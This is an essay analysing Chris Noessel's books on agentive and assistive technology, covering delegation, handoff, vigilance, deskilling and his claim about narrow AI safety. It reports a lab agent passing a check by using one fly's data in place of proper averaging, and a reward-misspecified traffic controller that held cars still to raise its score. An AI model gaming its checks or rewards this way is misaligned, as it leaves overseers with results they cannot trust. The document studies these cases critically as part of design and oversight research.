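# Chris Noessel's "Designing Agentive Technology" and its case for narrow, delegated AI

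## The book and what it means by "agentive"

Christopher Noessel's *Designing Agentive Technology* (2017) is a book for designers about software that does a task for someone while they attend to something else. Its examples are mostly modest, such as a spam filter, a robot vacuum cleaner, a thermostat and a machine that feeds the cat. Noessel is an interaction designer, someone who plans how people use software and how it responds. When the book came out, he managed IBM's design practice for travel and transport clients. Designers already knew him for *Make It So* (2012), a book he wrote with Nathan Shedroff on lessons from science fiction interfaces, and for a blog on the same subject.

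Noessel says in the book's *Frequently Asked Questions* that he had designed several systems of this kind and, on about the third, noticed the same patterns recurring. He looked for a book that approached them from the user's side, found none and wrote one. In a 2026 podcast he told the design teachers Martelaro and Saffer that two of the cases that set him thinking were his own automatic cat feeder, which ran while he was away and could not watch it, and an automated investment service he was helping a client design. The first part of the book, "Seeing", defines the idea and gives its history. "Doing" describes the points at which a person has to deal with an agent, from setting it up to taking over from it. The closing chapters cover the design profession, ethics and what Noessel wants his readers to do next.

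### Narrow AI, and a thermostat that learns

Noessel's agents run on narrow AI, which he distinguished from general and super AI in *Untold AI*, a 2018 series on his blog Sci-fi interfaces. Narrow AI makes decisions and learns within one domain, but cannot apply what it knows to another. His real-world examples are the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Nest thermostat and self-driving cars. General AI, which he called speculative at the time, would think roughly as a human does and adapt readily to new domains, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Super AI would be orders of magnitude smarter than general AI. He admitted that three categories might prove too few. The distinction matters to the book because he thinks only narrow AI gets safer as it gets smarter.

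The opening chapter of *Designing Agentive Technology* introduces the idea of an agent through the history of the thermostat. The Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel, born in 1572, built what Noessel presents as the first automatic temperature regulator. As the air in an oven or incubator warmed, a column of mercury rose until it closed a damper on the heat source. When the air cooled, the mercury sank and the damper opened again. Drebbel could adjust the temperature by changing the height of the column. Noessel considers most later changes incremental, such as the addition of a thermometer, a round dial in the 1950s and computer circuits in the 1980s. Each of these thermostats held a set temperature, but someone had to reset it when the season, the time of day or the household's preferences changed.

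The Nest gets the date, the weather and the home's location through the home network, and it works out how long the house takes to warm up. It also stores the owners' adjustments and uses them later, so a family that turns the heat down in spring gets a cooler house the next spring. Unlike a correction to Drebbel's regulator, which changes one setting, a correction to the Nest changes how it chooses settings from then on.

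### The working definition

In the book's second chapter, *Fait Accompli*, Noessel describes the general steps an agent follows. It monitors a stream of data, which can be as simple as the clock or as large as every change to the contents of the web. The data can arrive continuously, like wind speed, or irregularly, like new photographs. When the agent detects a trigger in the stream, it applies rules and exceptions to determine whether and how to act. It then acts, and reports to its user when there is something the user needs to know. A spam filter can run for months without interrupting the user, other agents work until they need help, and some have to raise an alarm at once. Nearly all of them let the user check on them and change their instructions.

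Kitestring, a safety service for people going on first dates, goes through all of these steps on a very small scale. The user enters information about the date, an emergency contact and a check-in time. At that time, the service texts the user. If the user replies with the real safe word, it deletes the information and stops. If the user replies with a fake safe word or does not reply, it forwards the information to the emergency contact. A friend no longer has to spend the evening by the phone, and neither the friend nor the user has to keep the check-in in mind.

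Noessel's short definition of an agent is "a persistent, background assistant", though a page or so later he reserves the word "assistant" for something else. His longer definition says that an agent responds to its triggers with narrow artificial intelligence. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. Kitestring needs only a clock and a handful of if-then rules, and few engineers would call it AI. Noessel lists learning, and guessing what the user wants without being told, as advanced features that a sophisticated agent might have, so they aren't required. Drebbel's mercury also comes close to qualifying, because it responds when the temperature reaches a threshold and nobody has to stand beside it. Noessel's definition can accommodate such cases because he treats agency as a spectrum on which some things are more agentive than others. He considers it foundational that an agent does its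 work out of the user's sight and mind.

### Tool, assistant, agent, automation

In Sci-fi interfaces' *The Cloak of Levitation*, a set of posts from the same year as the book, Noessel uses a hammer to explain the neighbouring categories. An ordinary hammer is a tool that does nothing until the carpenter swings it. An assistive hammer might point out the best angle or use a gyroscope to straighten a crooked blow, but she still does the hammering and concentrates on the nail. An agent would be a "hammerbot" that she tells to put in a nail every decimetre along a plinth while she goes off to mix paint. The fourth category is automation, and Noessel described all four to Martelaro and Saffer by how much agency each leaves with the user.

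| Mode | Who does the task | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user | All of the agency |
| Assistant | The user, with help from the software | The main share |
| Agent | The software, by the user's preferences | A secondary share: setting terms, checking, correcting |
| Automation | The machine, on its makers' terms | Almost none |

A traveller looking for an international flight can get either of the two middle kinds of help. An assistant lays out the available flights and their trade-offs while the traveller chooses, to help them avoid overpaying or ending up with five layovers. An agent monitors all the airlines' offers over days or weeks and alerts the traveller when a ticket within their preferences appears. If it is confident enough and the traveller has authorised it, it may buy the ticket itself. The goal and the data are much the same in both cases, but Noessel distinguishes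 them by whether the traveller's attention is on the task during the search.

The pet feeder is a borderline case between agentive technology and automation. Its owner tells it how to feed the cat and it does most of the rest, but the owner still has to refill it, free food stuck in the rotors, and occasionally change or pause the schedule. Noessel says this maintenance and customisation separate the feeder from automation. Maintenance is a weak criterion, because a bottling line also needs people to fill it and clear its jams. Customisation is a better one, and Noessel relies on it alone in the posts on the Cloak, where he argues that users can tune an agent's behaviour to their taste but automation does not allow this.

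Andrew Clark, who publishes summaries of design books, lists four questions from the chapter in his summary of *Designing Agentive Technology*. They help decide whether a task suits an agent by asking whether a person can delegate it, whether the trigger is measurable, whether the task needs human focus, and whether it can succeed without the user's input or preferences. The last question is presumably meant to identify automation, since a user has nothing to set if nobody's preferences affect the result.

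The distinction between tools and agents is older than the book. Parry, in *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, goes back to a 1989 essay by the computer scientist Alan Kay, who held that people extend themselves either by manipulating tools or by managing others who work towards their goals. Noessel turns this distinction into instructions for designers, with the hammer as his model tool and the valet as his model agent. A tool's designer works on controls and immediate feedback and hopes the user will become absorbed in the task, while an agent's designer works on making setup easy and the rare moments of contact clear enough to act on, since the user will come to them without context.

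In Noessel's scheme, an ordinary web search is a tool, because the user types a query and gets the results straight back. A saved search that notifies the user of new results is an agent, and it needs different instructions. A search for green Ted Baker shirts at $53 in San Francisco may find the right shirt today, but as a saved search it will probably find nothing for years. The user has to tell the agent about an interest, which is vaguer than a query, and Noessel thinks the agent may have to help the user express it.

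He deals with the other borderline cases more quickly:

- Chatbots help in real time, while the user is there typing, so he would call them conversational assistants. He concedes that the name "conversational agent" has already stuck.
- Robots may run agentive software, but an agent is not tied to one body. Noessel imagines a health agent that lives on his phone, uses the bathroom scale when he steps on it, and moves to the exercise machine at the gym.
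- Human services resemble agents closely, since people let a postal service or an anaesthesiologist act for them. The difference is that a service designer can count on the staff's common sense, and a software designer cannot.

Many products don't fit neatly into one category. Noessel puts the iPhone's autocorrect closer to assistive technology, although it often changes words before the writer notices. In his 2026 book on assistants, he compares the assistant to a hunting dog, which works alongside its owner, and the agent to a guard dog, which has a broader remit and more autonomy. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Designing Assistant Technology*, he also acknowledges in the book that sophisticated products move between the modes. The labels therefore describe how a product is being used at a given moment. Noessel made the same point in 2017, when he called agency a "mode of relationship" between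 user and agent.

### Is a light switch an agent?

Noessel himself raises the objection that his definition could make a light switch an agent. The switch monitors a stream of data, the position of its lever, and turns the lamp on or off on somebody's behalf when that position changes. By the same reasoning, every key on a keyboard is an agent. Noessel replies that one could argue this, but he doubts that doing so is useful. He writes that a definition of agentive technology is less a testable aspect of a device than a productive way for designers, managers and citizens to think. Someone who thinks of the light switch only as a product will design a nicer switch, while someone who thinks of the problem as one that an agent could solve may arrive at a motion detector.

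Noessel concedes a lot here, because if no feature of a device settles whether it is agentive, nobody can count agents, write a rule that applies only to agents, or prove him wrong about a particular case. The concept has to be judged by whether it helps people design better things, and the motion detector illustrates that benefit but hardly proves it. He also concedes more than he needed to about the light switch. He classed the hammer and web search as tools because the user is present and the effect is immediate, and the same is true of the switch. Devices like Drebbel's regulator are harder to classify because they run unattended but have almost no intelligence, and for those he offers only the spectrum.

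Philosophers who want a stricter definition look at how the agent works internally. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, proposes that an agent must be able to model what would follow from different actions it might take. Kitestring and the pet feeder would fail that test. A chess program would have a better claim to being an agent because it compares the positions its possible moves lead to, even if its user watches the board the whole time. This definition and Noessel's address different questions, but English uses the word "agent" for both. *The word agent is ambiguous*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes an agent who works for a principal, as an estate agent does, from one who effectively pursues goals of any kind. Noessel's 2017 concept fits the first sense. In a later talk, *AI of the now*, Noessel (2024) described an agent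 as anything able to take actions and choose among them, which is closer to the second sense, though he still had agents acting for a principal.

### Is it fair to automation?

Noessel writes that automation aims to remove the human from the system, while agentive technology explicitly serves a human, and that the two fields therefore have distinct intentions. The psychologist Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives some support to his description of automation, stating that the "classic aim" is to replace human control, planning and problem solving with machines and computers.

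But Bainbridge's paper is about the operators who remain when designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave people to deal with abnormal conditions. She discusses how this can make the problems with the operator larger, and how a person and a computer might collaborate instead. Early in the paper, she cites Bibby and colleagues (1975) for the point that automated systems "still are man-machine systems". Clark, in *Ironies of Automation*, also quotes her addition that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the controls become more advanced. Her field has therefore spent decades on the question that Noessel presents as specific to agentive design.

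Noessel knew this research. According to Clark's notes, the book's fourth chapter covers Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, Bainbridge's work, and a scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The scale runs from fully manual to fully autonomous. On its middle steps, the machine suggests an action, asks for approval, allows time for a veto, or reports afterwards what it has done. Automation researchers therefore described touchpoints before Noessel did, though not by that name. His examples also overlap with automation, since he counts ship and aircraft autopilots as agents.

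So the distinction is unfair as a description of a research field. It works better as a description of a design team's goal, which may be a process that needs nobody or one that keeps following one person's wishes. Noessel's publisher no longer seems to treat the two words as opposites. In the interview *What Your Machines Should Do* (2026), a design teacher discusses a forthcoming Rosenfeld Media book on "human-centered automation".

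### "Agentive" and "agentic"

In 2017 Noessel joked that he was starting a quest to rescue the word "agentive" from obscurity. A similar word, "agentic", then became more common as the industry's term for AI systems that plan and act over many steps. Noessel told Martelaro and Saffer that people who mishear "agentic" still come looking for his book.

In the *Frequently Asked Questions* of *Designing Assistant Technology*, Noessel (2026) uses "agentic" for the architecture at the back end and "agentive" for what the user deals with at the front. He makes the same distinction in the glossary of his blog, Sci-fi interfaces. In an agentic system, several software agents each handle part of a user's request. In his 2024 talk, for example, he described a large language model handing out subtasks to specialised agents. An agentive system works for its user, following the user's preferences, while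 the user's attention is elsewhere. A system can be one without being the other. A saved search is agentive and needs no language model. A chatbot that divides a question among five specialised models while its user waits for the answer is agentic, but for that user it is still an assistant.

The distinction is useful, but not everyone draws it the same way. Abel (2025), in *Agentic vs. Agentive AI*, draws a similar one for technical writers, between what an AI can do and how it supports its users. A paper that Downes summarises uses "agentic" for systems that depend on tools and workflows organised from outside, and "agentive" for systems that get their abilities from their internal organisation. People in the industry also use "agentic" more loosely than Noessel does, applying it to a single model that works through a long task by itself.

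A current coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs code on a programmer's instructions, is agentic by any definition. Whether it is agentive depends on how the programmer uses it. It is an assistant if the programmer reads each change and approves each step, but very like the hammerbot if the programmer hands over a bug and leaves it to work. If the program also starts by itself whenever a test fails or a customer reports a fault, it has a data stream and a trigger, and it meets every part of the 2017 definition except "narrow". A language model that can both repair software and explain algebra carries its knowledge across domains, which Noessel says narrow AI cannot do. In 2026 he no longer offers a definition of AI and says that a fuzzy understanding will do.

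The same person can also gradually move from one mode to the other. Martelaro compares watching an AI operate his computer to the day he got his robot vacuum cleaner, when he watched it for about half an hour to see whether it would get stuck. Later he thought of it only when it did. De Halleux's *Agents are power tools* offers software engineers a different model in its title. The model fits a supervised session well enough, but it fits less well once the programmer has left the room, because a tool in Noessel's scheme stays in the user's hand. At the time of the podcast, Noessel had not given Claude permission to operate his machine. He said he would rather have it tell him where to go and make him follow so that he learned the way, which would make it an assistant in his terms.

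## How a person keeps charge of a delegated task

An agent is useful because its user can ignore it, but a user who ignores it will not notice when it goes wrong. Checking every step is safer but uses up much of the time the agent saves. Noessel proposes replacing constant attention with occasional touchpoints, or moments of contact. In his 2024 talk, he counted 27 use cases for agents, including setup, monitoring, handoff and disengagement. He does not want an agent to ask about everything. He said a surgeon should not ask him where to put the incision, because that is the surgeon's expertise.

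### Mr. McGregor, from setup to disengagement

The 2017 book's running example is an imaginary gardening service called Mr. McGregor, which shares its name with the gardener in *The Tale of Peter Rabbit*. A garden makes a good example because it needs small decisions for months and its owner can easily forget about it for a week.

The owner first has to learn what the service can do. According to Clark's notes, Noessel suggests sample results and a trial run. Limits are harder to get across, and Noessel advises designers not to make an agent seem human, so that people don't expect human abilities from it. A kindly gardener's voice would lead the owner to expect a gardener's common sense, and a product name like "Mr. McGregor" could create the same expectation.

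The owner then sets goals, preferences and permissions. For a garden, the goal might be tomatoes by August, a preference might be no pesticides, and a permission might let the service spend $40 a month on seedlings without asking. Noessel recommends starting from sensible defaults and observing how the user already does the task, so that setup doesn't become a long questionnaire. The agent still needs permission to use private data.

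An agent that can do little harm can start right away, but for high-stakes agents, Noessel tells designers in *Understanding the Happy Path of Agentive Technologies* to plan a test drive. The test can run on a compressed schedule, so a garden's owner could review a season of planting and watering in a few minutes and object to parts of it. After launch, an agent that is waiting for its trigger looks just like one that has broken, so the owner of a garden in January needs some sign that the service is still running.

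Noessel argues that a working agent should interrupt the user in proportion to what is at stake. It should report a finished job with a log entry or a quiet sound, and offer a suggestion only when its confidence is high. If a trend looks bad, it should send a short alert that gives the problem, the threshold, what the agent is doing and what the user should do. If a problem is critical, it should contact the user immediately. Noessel also wants some routine contact when nothing is wrong, at a frequency the user can change, so that the user doesn't forget the agent.

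The user can also pause the agent or work alongside it. An owner who pauses the watering in a wet week may forget to restart it, so the agent has to show that it is paused and what it may be missing. An owner working alongside the agent could plant one bed by hand, which would keep them in practice and let them compare the two results and decide how far to trust the service.

Sooner or later, the service will act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should. Suppose it waters a garden bed whenever soil moisture falls below a threshold. Watering a bed that didn't need it is a false positive, and failing to water a dry bed is a false negative. A higher threshold means fewer dry beds but more wasted water, so the right setting depends on which mistake the owner minds more. Noessel's tuning controls let users skip a single case, list things the agent should always or never act on, or write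 a rule in restricted everyday language while the software previews its effects. All of these depend on the user noticing the error. People using a spam filter easily notice junk in their inbox, but they may not find a real email in the spam folder for months.

Users can tune the triggers that determine when the agent acts and the behaviours that follow. To change a behaviour, the owner might revise the goal, by asking for more beans and fewer tomatoes, or the method, by having the service water at dawn. Noessel suggests physical demonstrations for some methods and menus or conversation for others. A user who no longer needs the agent should be able to stop using it easily. Noessel also asks designers to plan for the user's death, when somebody else may have to take over whatever the agent was managing.

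This advice comes from design practice, and designers of language-model agents now recommend similar controls. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) includes an "intent preview" and an "autonomy dial", which let the user settle the plan and the agent's limits before it acts. Noessel's 2024 talk also covers plan previews, which matter more for a language model that writes its own plan than for a thermostat.

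### Handoff and takeback

When an agent can't handle a situation, it hands the task to its user, another person or another machine, and the user may later give the task back. Noessel calls handoff and takeback the Achilles' heel of agentive systems. A person who takes over gets a case that was too hard for the software, and was probably busy with something else. Mr. McGregor's owner might have a few days to read up on an unfamiliar blight, but the driver of a self-driving car that can't interpret the road ahead may have a few seconds.

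Asking the person to watch throughout does not solve this, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth found in research for the Royal Air Force on how long radar operators could search effectively. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he seated people alone in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step and the observer had to press a key. Over two hours, observers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half hour.

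Noessel's claim that vigilance declines significantly after about 30 minutes goes back to this work. The figure is rough, since Mackworth counted in half-hour blocks and the decline may have begun earlier. His observers still caught most of the signals at the end, but missing a quarter of them would be intolerable in a driver. Mackworth found that people kept up their initial performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. That schedule is practical for a radar crew but doesn't help someone alone in a car.

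Bainbridge repeats the half-hour limit in *Ironies of Automation* and adds that an operator who only monitors a plant loses manual skill. The operator also becomes slower to recall how the plant behaves, because people most easily retrieve the knowledge they use often. Monitoring also leaves the operator without a current picture of the process. She says operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Someone who answers an alarm doesn't get that time. Her paper is a short review rather than an experiment, but she argues convincingly that operators of more reliable machines get less practice before a failure.

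Fading vigilance matters most when someone is supposed to be monitoring the system, as in a partly automated car. Nobody monitors a spam filter, so the problem doesn't arise there. Deskilling is the more serious problem for Noessel's agents, because a user who gets a perfect alert still has to know what to do.

One of Noessel's remedies is an intermediary, such as a remote operator who takes over before the user has to. Nearby vehicles could also share sensor data. A remote operator who handles other people's emergencies all day stays in practice, but a single storm could put hundreds of cars in trouble at once and leave too few operators to help them. Noessel's case for intermediaries is based on reasoning about staffing rather than on experiments.

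Noessel also recommends regular takeover drills, on the real task or in a realistic simulation. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. The IBM experiment that Noessel describes in his later work is only indirectly relevant to such practice.

Noessel wants displays to warn users early by showing a value moving towards its threshold, so that they can start to understand the situation before they have to act. In *Take Over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice before they had to take control. Drivers with less notice decided faster but generally made worse decisions. The experiment supports giving people more time, but it did not test Noessel's trend displays.

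For the handoff, Noessel recommends a persistent map or similar display that the user can read quickly, and emergency cues that name the action, such as "grab the steering wheel". At takeback, the user signals that they are ready for the agent to resume, and a brief period of reassurance follows. Uppsala University's *New publication on handovers in human computer interaction* (2025) presents research that treats a handover as involving communication, organisational structures and a shared understanding of the task, as well as this exchange of control. A hospital, for example, would have to decide who may accept a handoff as well as what appears on the screen.

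### Why Noessel prefers fluid agency to fixed levels

Noessel prefers to treat agency as fluid. He starts from the goals and workflow of a person or team, then looks for agentive or assistive tools that let people and machines observe, predict and direct one another. Designers could instead try to avoid awkward handoffs by fixing in advance how much the machine may do, using a scale such as the ten-level one that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000.

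Noessel draws on Jeffrey Bradshaw's criticism that a single scale confuses self-sufficiency (how well a machine can manage without help) with self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). The gardening service Mr. McGregor might be able to run the whole garden but have permission only to water it, while another service might have permission to do everything but be so unskilled that it kills half the plants.

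This criticism applies more to the scale as people often quote it than to the original paper. Parasuraman and colleagues applied their levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system could be highly automated in analysis while leaving the decision to a person. They also discussed systems whose level of automation changes with the circumstances, which goes part of the way towards what Noessel wants.

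Levels remain popular because they make permissions easy to explain. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani applies them to coding agents. At his first level, the agent asks before doing anything consequential, and at the second, the programmer delegates a bounded task and defines what counts as finished. He says the first level fails because, after enough requests, all approvals feel the same, and some programmers end up agreeing to let the agent be responsible. The official level stays the same, but the programmer has much less real control. Noessel's fluid account explains this failure better than the scale does.

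### When the agent chooses the method

Users can easily picture what most of the agents in Noessel's 2017 book do. Passi and Singh (2026) write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people delegate discretion as well as action to current agents, because these agents also decide how to reach the goal. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it.

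In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

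The fly test exposes a gap in the idea of tuning, because the result looked right and only the method was wrong. A thermostat's owner can notice its mistakes by feeling cold. Reviewing an agent's method can be a large job. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. They argue that asking a model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for reviewing the method, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

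Another case supports Noessel's preference for displays that people can take in at a glance. An agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher, Ryo, checked a plot of the front legs, whose traces should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible if every label was off by one video frame, which could happen when the agent moved data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. Ryo worried about this error because he knew the work, and someone who had lost that knowledge would have had little reason to.

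The laboratory also debated how much to tell an agent before it started, which Passi and Singh call steering and Noessel would call setup. A sparse prompt left more of the method to the agent, while a detailed one risked doing the scientific thinking for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, although Ryo had expected it to produce more output because the agent would have to explore. The detailed prompt took more effort from the scientists and cost the laboratory more money because it used more tokens, the units of text that determine the price.

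These cases come from people whose job was to find faults in agents, so they don't show how common such faults are. Ordinary users would probably catch fewer of them. Passi and Singh conclude that the user should not be solely responsible for oversight. They want builders to let people click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people time to do the work. Noessel's life cycle deals much less with employers who make someone responsible for an agent without giving them that time.

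### Over-reliance and *Designing Assistant Technology*

Noessel turned to the human side of this problem in his 2026 book on assistants, which describes how an assistant can help people perceive, know, plan, perform and reflect, and then covers the risks. In the book's *Frequently Asked Questions*, he writes that he is more worried than he was in 2017, and apologises if the idea of agents has emboldened companies to replace workers. He said on the Rosenfeld Review podcast that any assistant carries a risk of dependence, but AI makes it more serious. Deskilling leaves a person less able to do the task alone, and over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

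The book opens with Google Maps. Noessel learned to find his way around Houston in about a year, but after about three years of following directions in the much smaller San Francisco, he could not place the Richmond, one of its neighbourhoods. In his 2025 talk *Over-reliance and deskilling*, he explains how he and some colleagues at IBM tested the effect. Fifteen volunteers made a simulated commute through Seattle with 12 decision points. They followed a map with turn-by-turn directions from Monday to Thursday, then had to navigate without it on Friday. Decision time, which the team used as a measure of confidence, worsened by 48 per cent between Thursday and Friday.

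Another 15 people used the same map for two days and a modified one for the next two. The modified map gave them a goal, such as a particular highway, and stayed quiet unless they chose a slower route or a wrong turn. On Friday, without the phone, their decision times improved by 19 per cent.

The result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The groups were small, and the first group had never learned the route, so the test measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of a skill. Noessel also compared each group's Friday with its own Thursday, when the two groups were using different maps. He suggests that the second group had been losing time on Thursday by double-checking the phone. If so, some of the 19 per cent came from removing a distraction. Comparing the two groups' Friday times directly would be more informative.

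A medical study that Noessel cites gives better evidence of deskilling because its participants already had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so changes in workload or patients may have contributed to the fall. In his talk, Noessel mistakenly describes the doctors as reading X-rays in Portugal.

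As evidence of over-reliance, Noessel told the audience that people working with an AI that was wrong did 6.4 times worse than people without one. He attributed this to a study of consultants, but his slide credits a study of medical decisions. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the number needs a clear source before a designer uses it.

Colleagues at IBM objected to the navigation work on business grounds. They said AI systems are available about 99.99 per cent of the time, so few companies would pay to prepare for an outage. Noessel told Martelaro and Saffer that some went further and said business leaders want deskilled workers, who are cheaper and easier to replace. He won more interest by talking about over-reliance, which causes harm while the AI is running. It does so only when the AI is also wrong, so comparing the 0.01 per cent of the time the AI is down with the 99.99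 per cent it is running exaggerates his case.

He then applied the idea to IBM Maximo, software that helps engineers inspect bridges and tunnels. An AI reduces thousands of drone photographs to a small stack with possible defects marked. A false alarm wastes a repair crew's trip, while a missed crack can endanger lives. In the design that Noessel calls "human goes first", the software occasionally hides the AI's marks and has the engineer outline and classify the defects, then compares the two sets of answers. The company can use anything the AI missed to improve the model, and the engineer gets a short lesson and a quiz after missing something the AI found.

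This puts the takeover drill from the 2017 book into an ordinary working day, so the engineer can practise without waiting for an emergency. The Maximo version was speculative, and Noessel reports no measured improvement in inspections. His team chose quarterly practice as a first guess, with a snooze button for busy days. He would like the software to adjust the frequency to each person's skill, but he told Martelaro and Saffer that his team did not work out how.

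Getting people to accept the practice may be harder. "Human goes first" is a cognitive forcing function, a method that makes users think before they accept an answer, and Noessel says that users generally hate such methods. When he taught them at an IBM studio in Kochi, India, a designer told him that they "cannot be designed" because her job was to delight users. He replied that designers have to measure how well people do the task as well as how much they enjoy it. But he also found that the quick, intuitive thinkers who are most prone to over-reliance dislike these methods the most and are the most likely to bypass them.

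## Does narrow AI get safer as it gets smarter?

In the *Frequently Asked Questions* of his 2017 book, Noessel has an imaginary critic accuse him of cheerfully bringing on an AI disaster. He replies that the critic should learn the difference between narrow and general AI, because "narrow AI gets safer as it gets smarter" and general AI does not. In 2018 he wrote more bluntly on Sci-fi interfaces that general AI gets more dangerous as it gets smarter. If both claims are true, designers can keep improving thermostats and gardening services without adding to the danger.

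Noessel asserts this in a sentence or two each time. A plausible reconstruction of the reasoning, based on both texts, has four steps:

1. A narrow system has no motives of its own.
2. Any harm it does therefore comes from its errors or from people misusing it.
3. A smarter system makes fewer errors.
4. A smarter narrow system is therefore safer.

The conclusion follows only if misuse doesn't get worse as the system improves. Noessel grants that people can misuse narrow AI, like any technology, but he doesn't explain why more intelligence would reduce misuse.

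Self-driving cars best support his view. In the interview *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs*, Labenz says that a self-driving car won't take over the world because it "can only do one thing". A car that gets better at recognising pedestrians will hit fewer of them, and it will still only be able to drive. But intelligence accounts for only part of that safety. The car's narrowness limits what it can do, and would do so even if the car were less intelligent.

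### Errors and badly stated goals

More intelligence reduces errors when a system has the right goal, but it can make things worse when the goal is a poor substitute for what people want. In the 2022 paper *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained AI systems to control some of the cars in simulated traffic merging onto a highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. A small neural network merged its cars into the traffic. A larger one earned a higher reward by holding its cars still so that the others could drive fast, which made the average commute much longer.

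That traffic controller was narrow and had no ulterior motives, yet it did more harm when it was more capable. In the 2018 post, Noessel warns that a badly "seeded" super AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its goals. A narrow system's side effects are smaller, but they can arise in the same way.

Biased software is a more favourable case for Noessel. In chapter 12, he recalls HP face recognition that failed on dark-skinned people, and a Nikon camera that kept asking whether people with "double eyelids" had blinked. He doubts that anyone intended either fault, and points out that once a bias is in software, people can expose and correct it. But they have to look for it, because overall accuracy can rise while the system gets no better for the people it was already failing. If accuracy rises from 95 to 99 per cent for nine tenths of users and stays at 70 per cent for the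 rest, overall accuracy rises from 92.5 to 96.1 per cent.

A lower error rate may not reduce the total number of errors, because people give more work to a system that does it well. If an agent's error rate halves but its owners give it five times as many tasks, it makes two and a half times as many errors. The owners will probably also check it less, as research on vigilance would predict, so each error may go unnoticed for longer.

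### Misuse

Noessel excludes autonomous weapons from his claim in a brief parenthesis. The exception is reasonable, but it is hard to limit to weapons. A weapon that identifies its targets more accurately may kill fewer bystanders, but it is more dangerous to the people its owner wants to kill. The danger of many other narrow systems also depends on what their owners use them for. Better face recognition would have fixed HP's problem, but it would also help a repressive government track the people HP's software failed to detect.

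Chapter 12 contains most of the evidence against the slogan. In it, Noessel looks for ways to abuse each part of his own definition of an agent. Agents are software, and most users can't inspect how software works. Agents also run while the user's attention is elsewhere, so the user may never learn that an agent is serving someone else.

His example is the shuffle function in Apple's iTunes. In 2008, rumours spread that it was less than random, and David Braue of the technology site CNET ran tests. The software seemed to favour songs from Apple's own store over songs copied from CDs, and artists from certain labels, notably Universal and Warner. Noessel presumes that private deals were responsible, but the tests could not establish this, and Apple denied the favouritism. His general point, which doesn't depend on Apple's guilt, is that a company can get away with favouring its partners as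 long as the effect is subtle, and a smarter shuffle could make it subtler.

Noessel wants product managers to build agents that outsiders can examine. Publishing the code would help experts do this and warn everyone else, though he notes that the fuss about iTunes soon died down.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through the data it monitors. Noessel's example is search engine optimisation, in which specialists work out what search engines look for and rewrite web pages to match. Even an agent built in good faith can therefore give bad results. He suggests that keeping the data clean might require more agents.

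His last concern is that an agent that adapts to its user builds up a detailed model of that person. Even emails and birthdays from a calendar can help an identity thief. The better the agent knows its user, the more useful its model is to a thief, so the risk grows with the kind of intelligence Noessel hopes for in a good agent.

He does say he isn't worried about the Roomba or the Orbit Yard Enforcer, a garden sprinkler that detects animals, "at least not in their current, well-constrained forms". The qualification was wise. Later Roombas had cameras to help them recognise obstacles, and in 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that photographs from test versions had ended up on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, was trying to make its vacuum cleaners smarter, and had sent images to a contractor whose workers labelled them for training.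 It said the photographs came from special development machines used by people who had agreed to the recording, not by ordinary customers.

None of this makes narrow agents a menace, and Noessel is similarly moderate in the chapter. He draws on the researcher Genevieve Bell's finding that people once expected electric light either to abolish crime or to let factory owners work their staff all night. The actual effects were mixed. Mixed effects are a more defensible forecast for agents, too, than a rule that they get safer as they improve.

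### General AI and the world's agentive rules

In 2018, Noessel feared general AI because it would approach "a semblance of sentience" and the threshold of superintelligence. He thought it would by definition have a convincing consciousness, so its motives would start to matter. But a system could plan across many domains without being conscious, and the traffic controller shows that harmful behaviour doesn't require consciousness. Breadth is a better reason for concern, because a system that can work in many domains has more ways to reach its goal, including some its designers never considered.

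According to Andrew Clark's notes on the 2017 book, Noessel expected general AI to take several decades and thought it might then make the usual designs for agents obsolete. He also warned that the drive to make agents smarter could start an arms race towards general AI. This warning undermines his reassurance about narrow AI. If competition to improve narrow agents pushes companies towards general ones, each safe improvement may also be a step towards the technology he considers dangerous.

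Mr. McGregor, an imaginary gardening service, shows how this could happen. Its makers might first add weather forecasts, then let it understand spoken complaints, order seedlings and dispute a bill with the supplier. Eventually, running the service on one general model would be cheaper than maintaining a separate system for each job.

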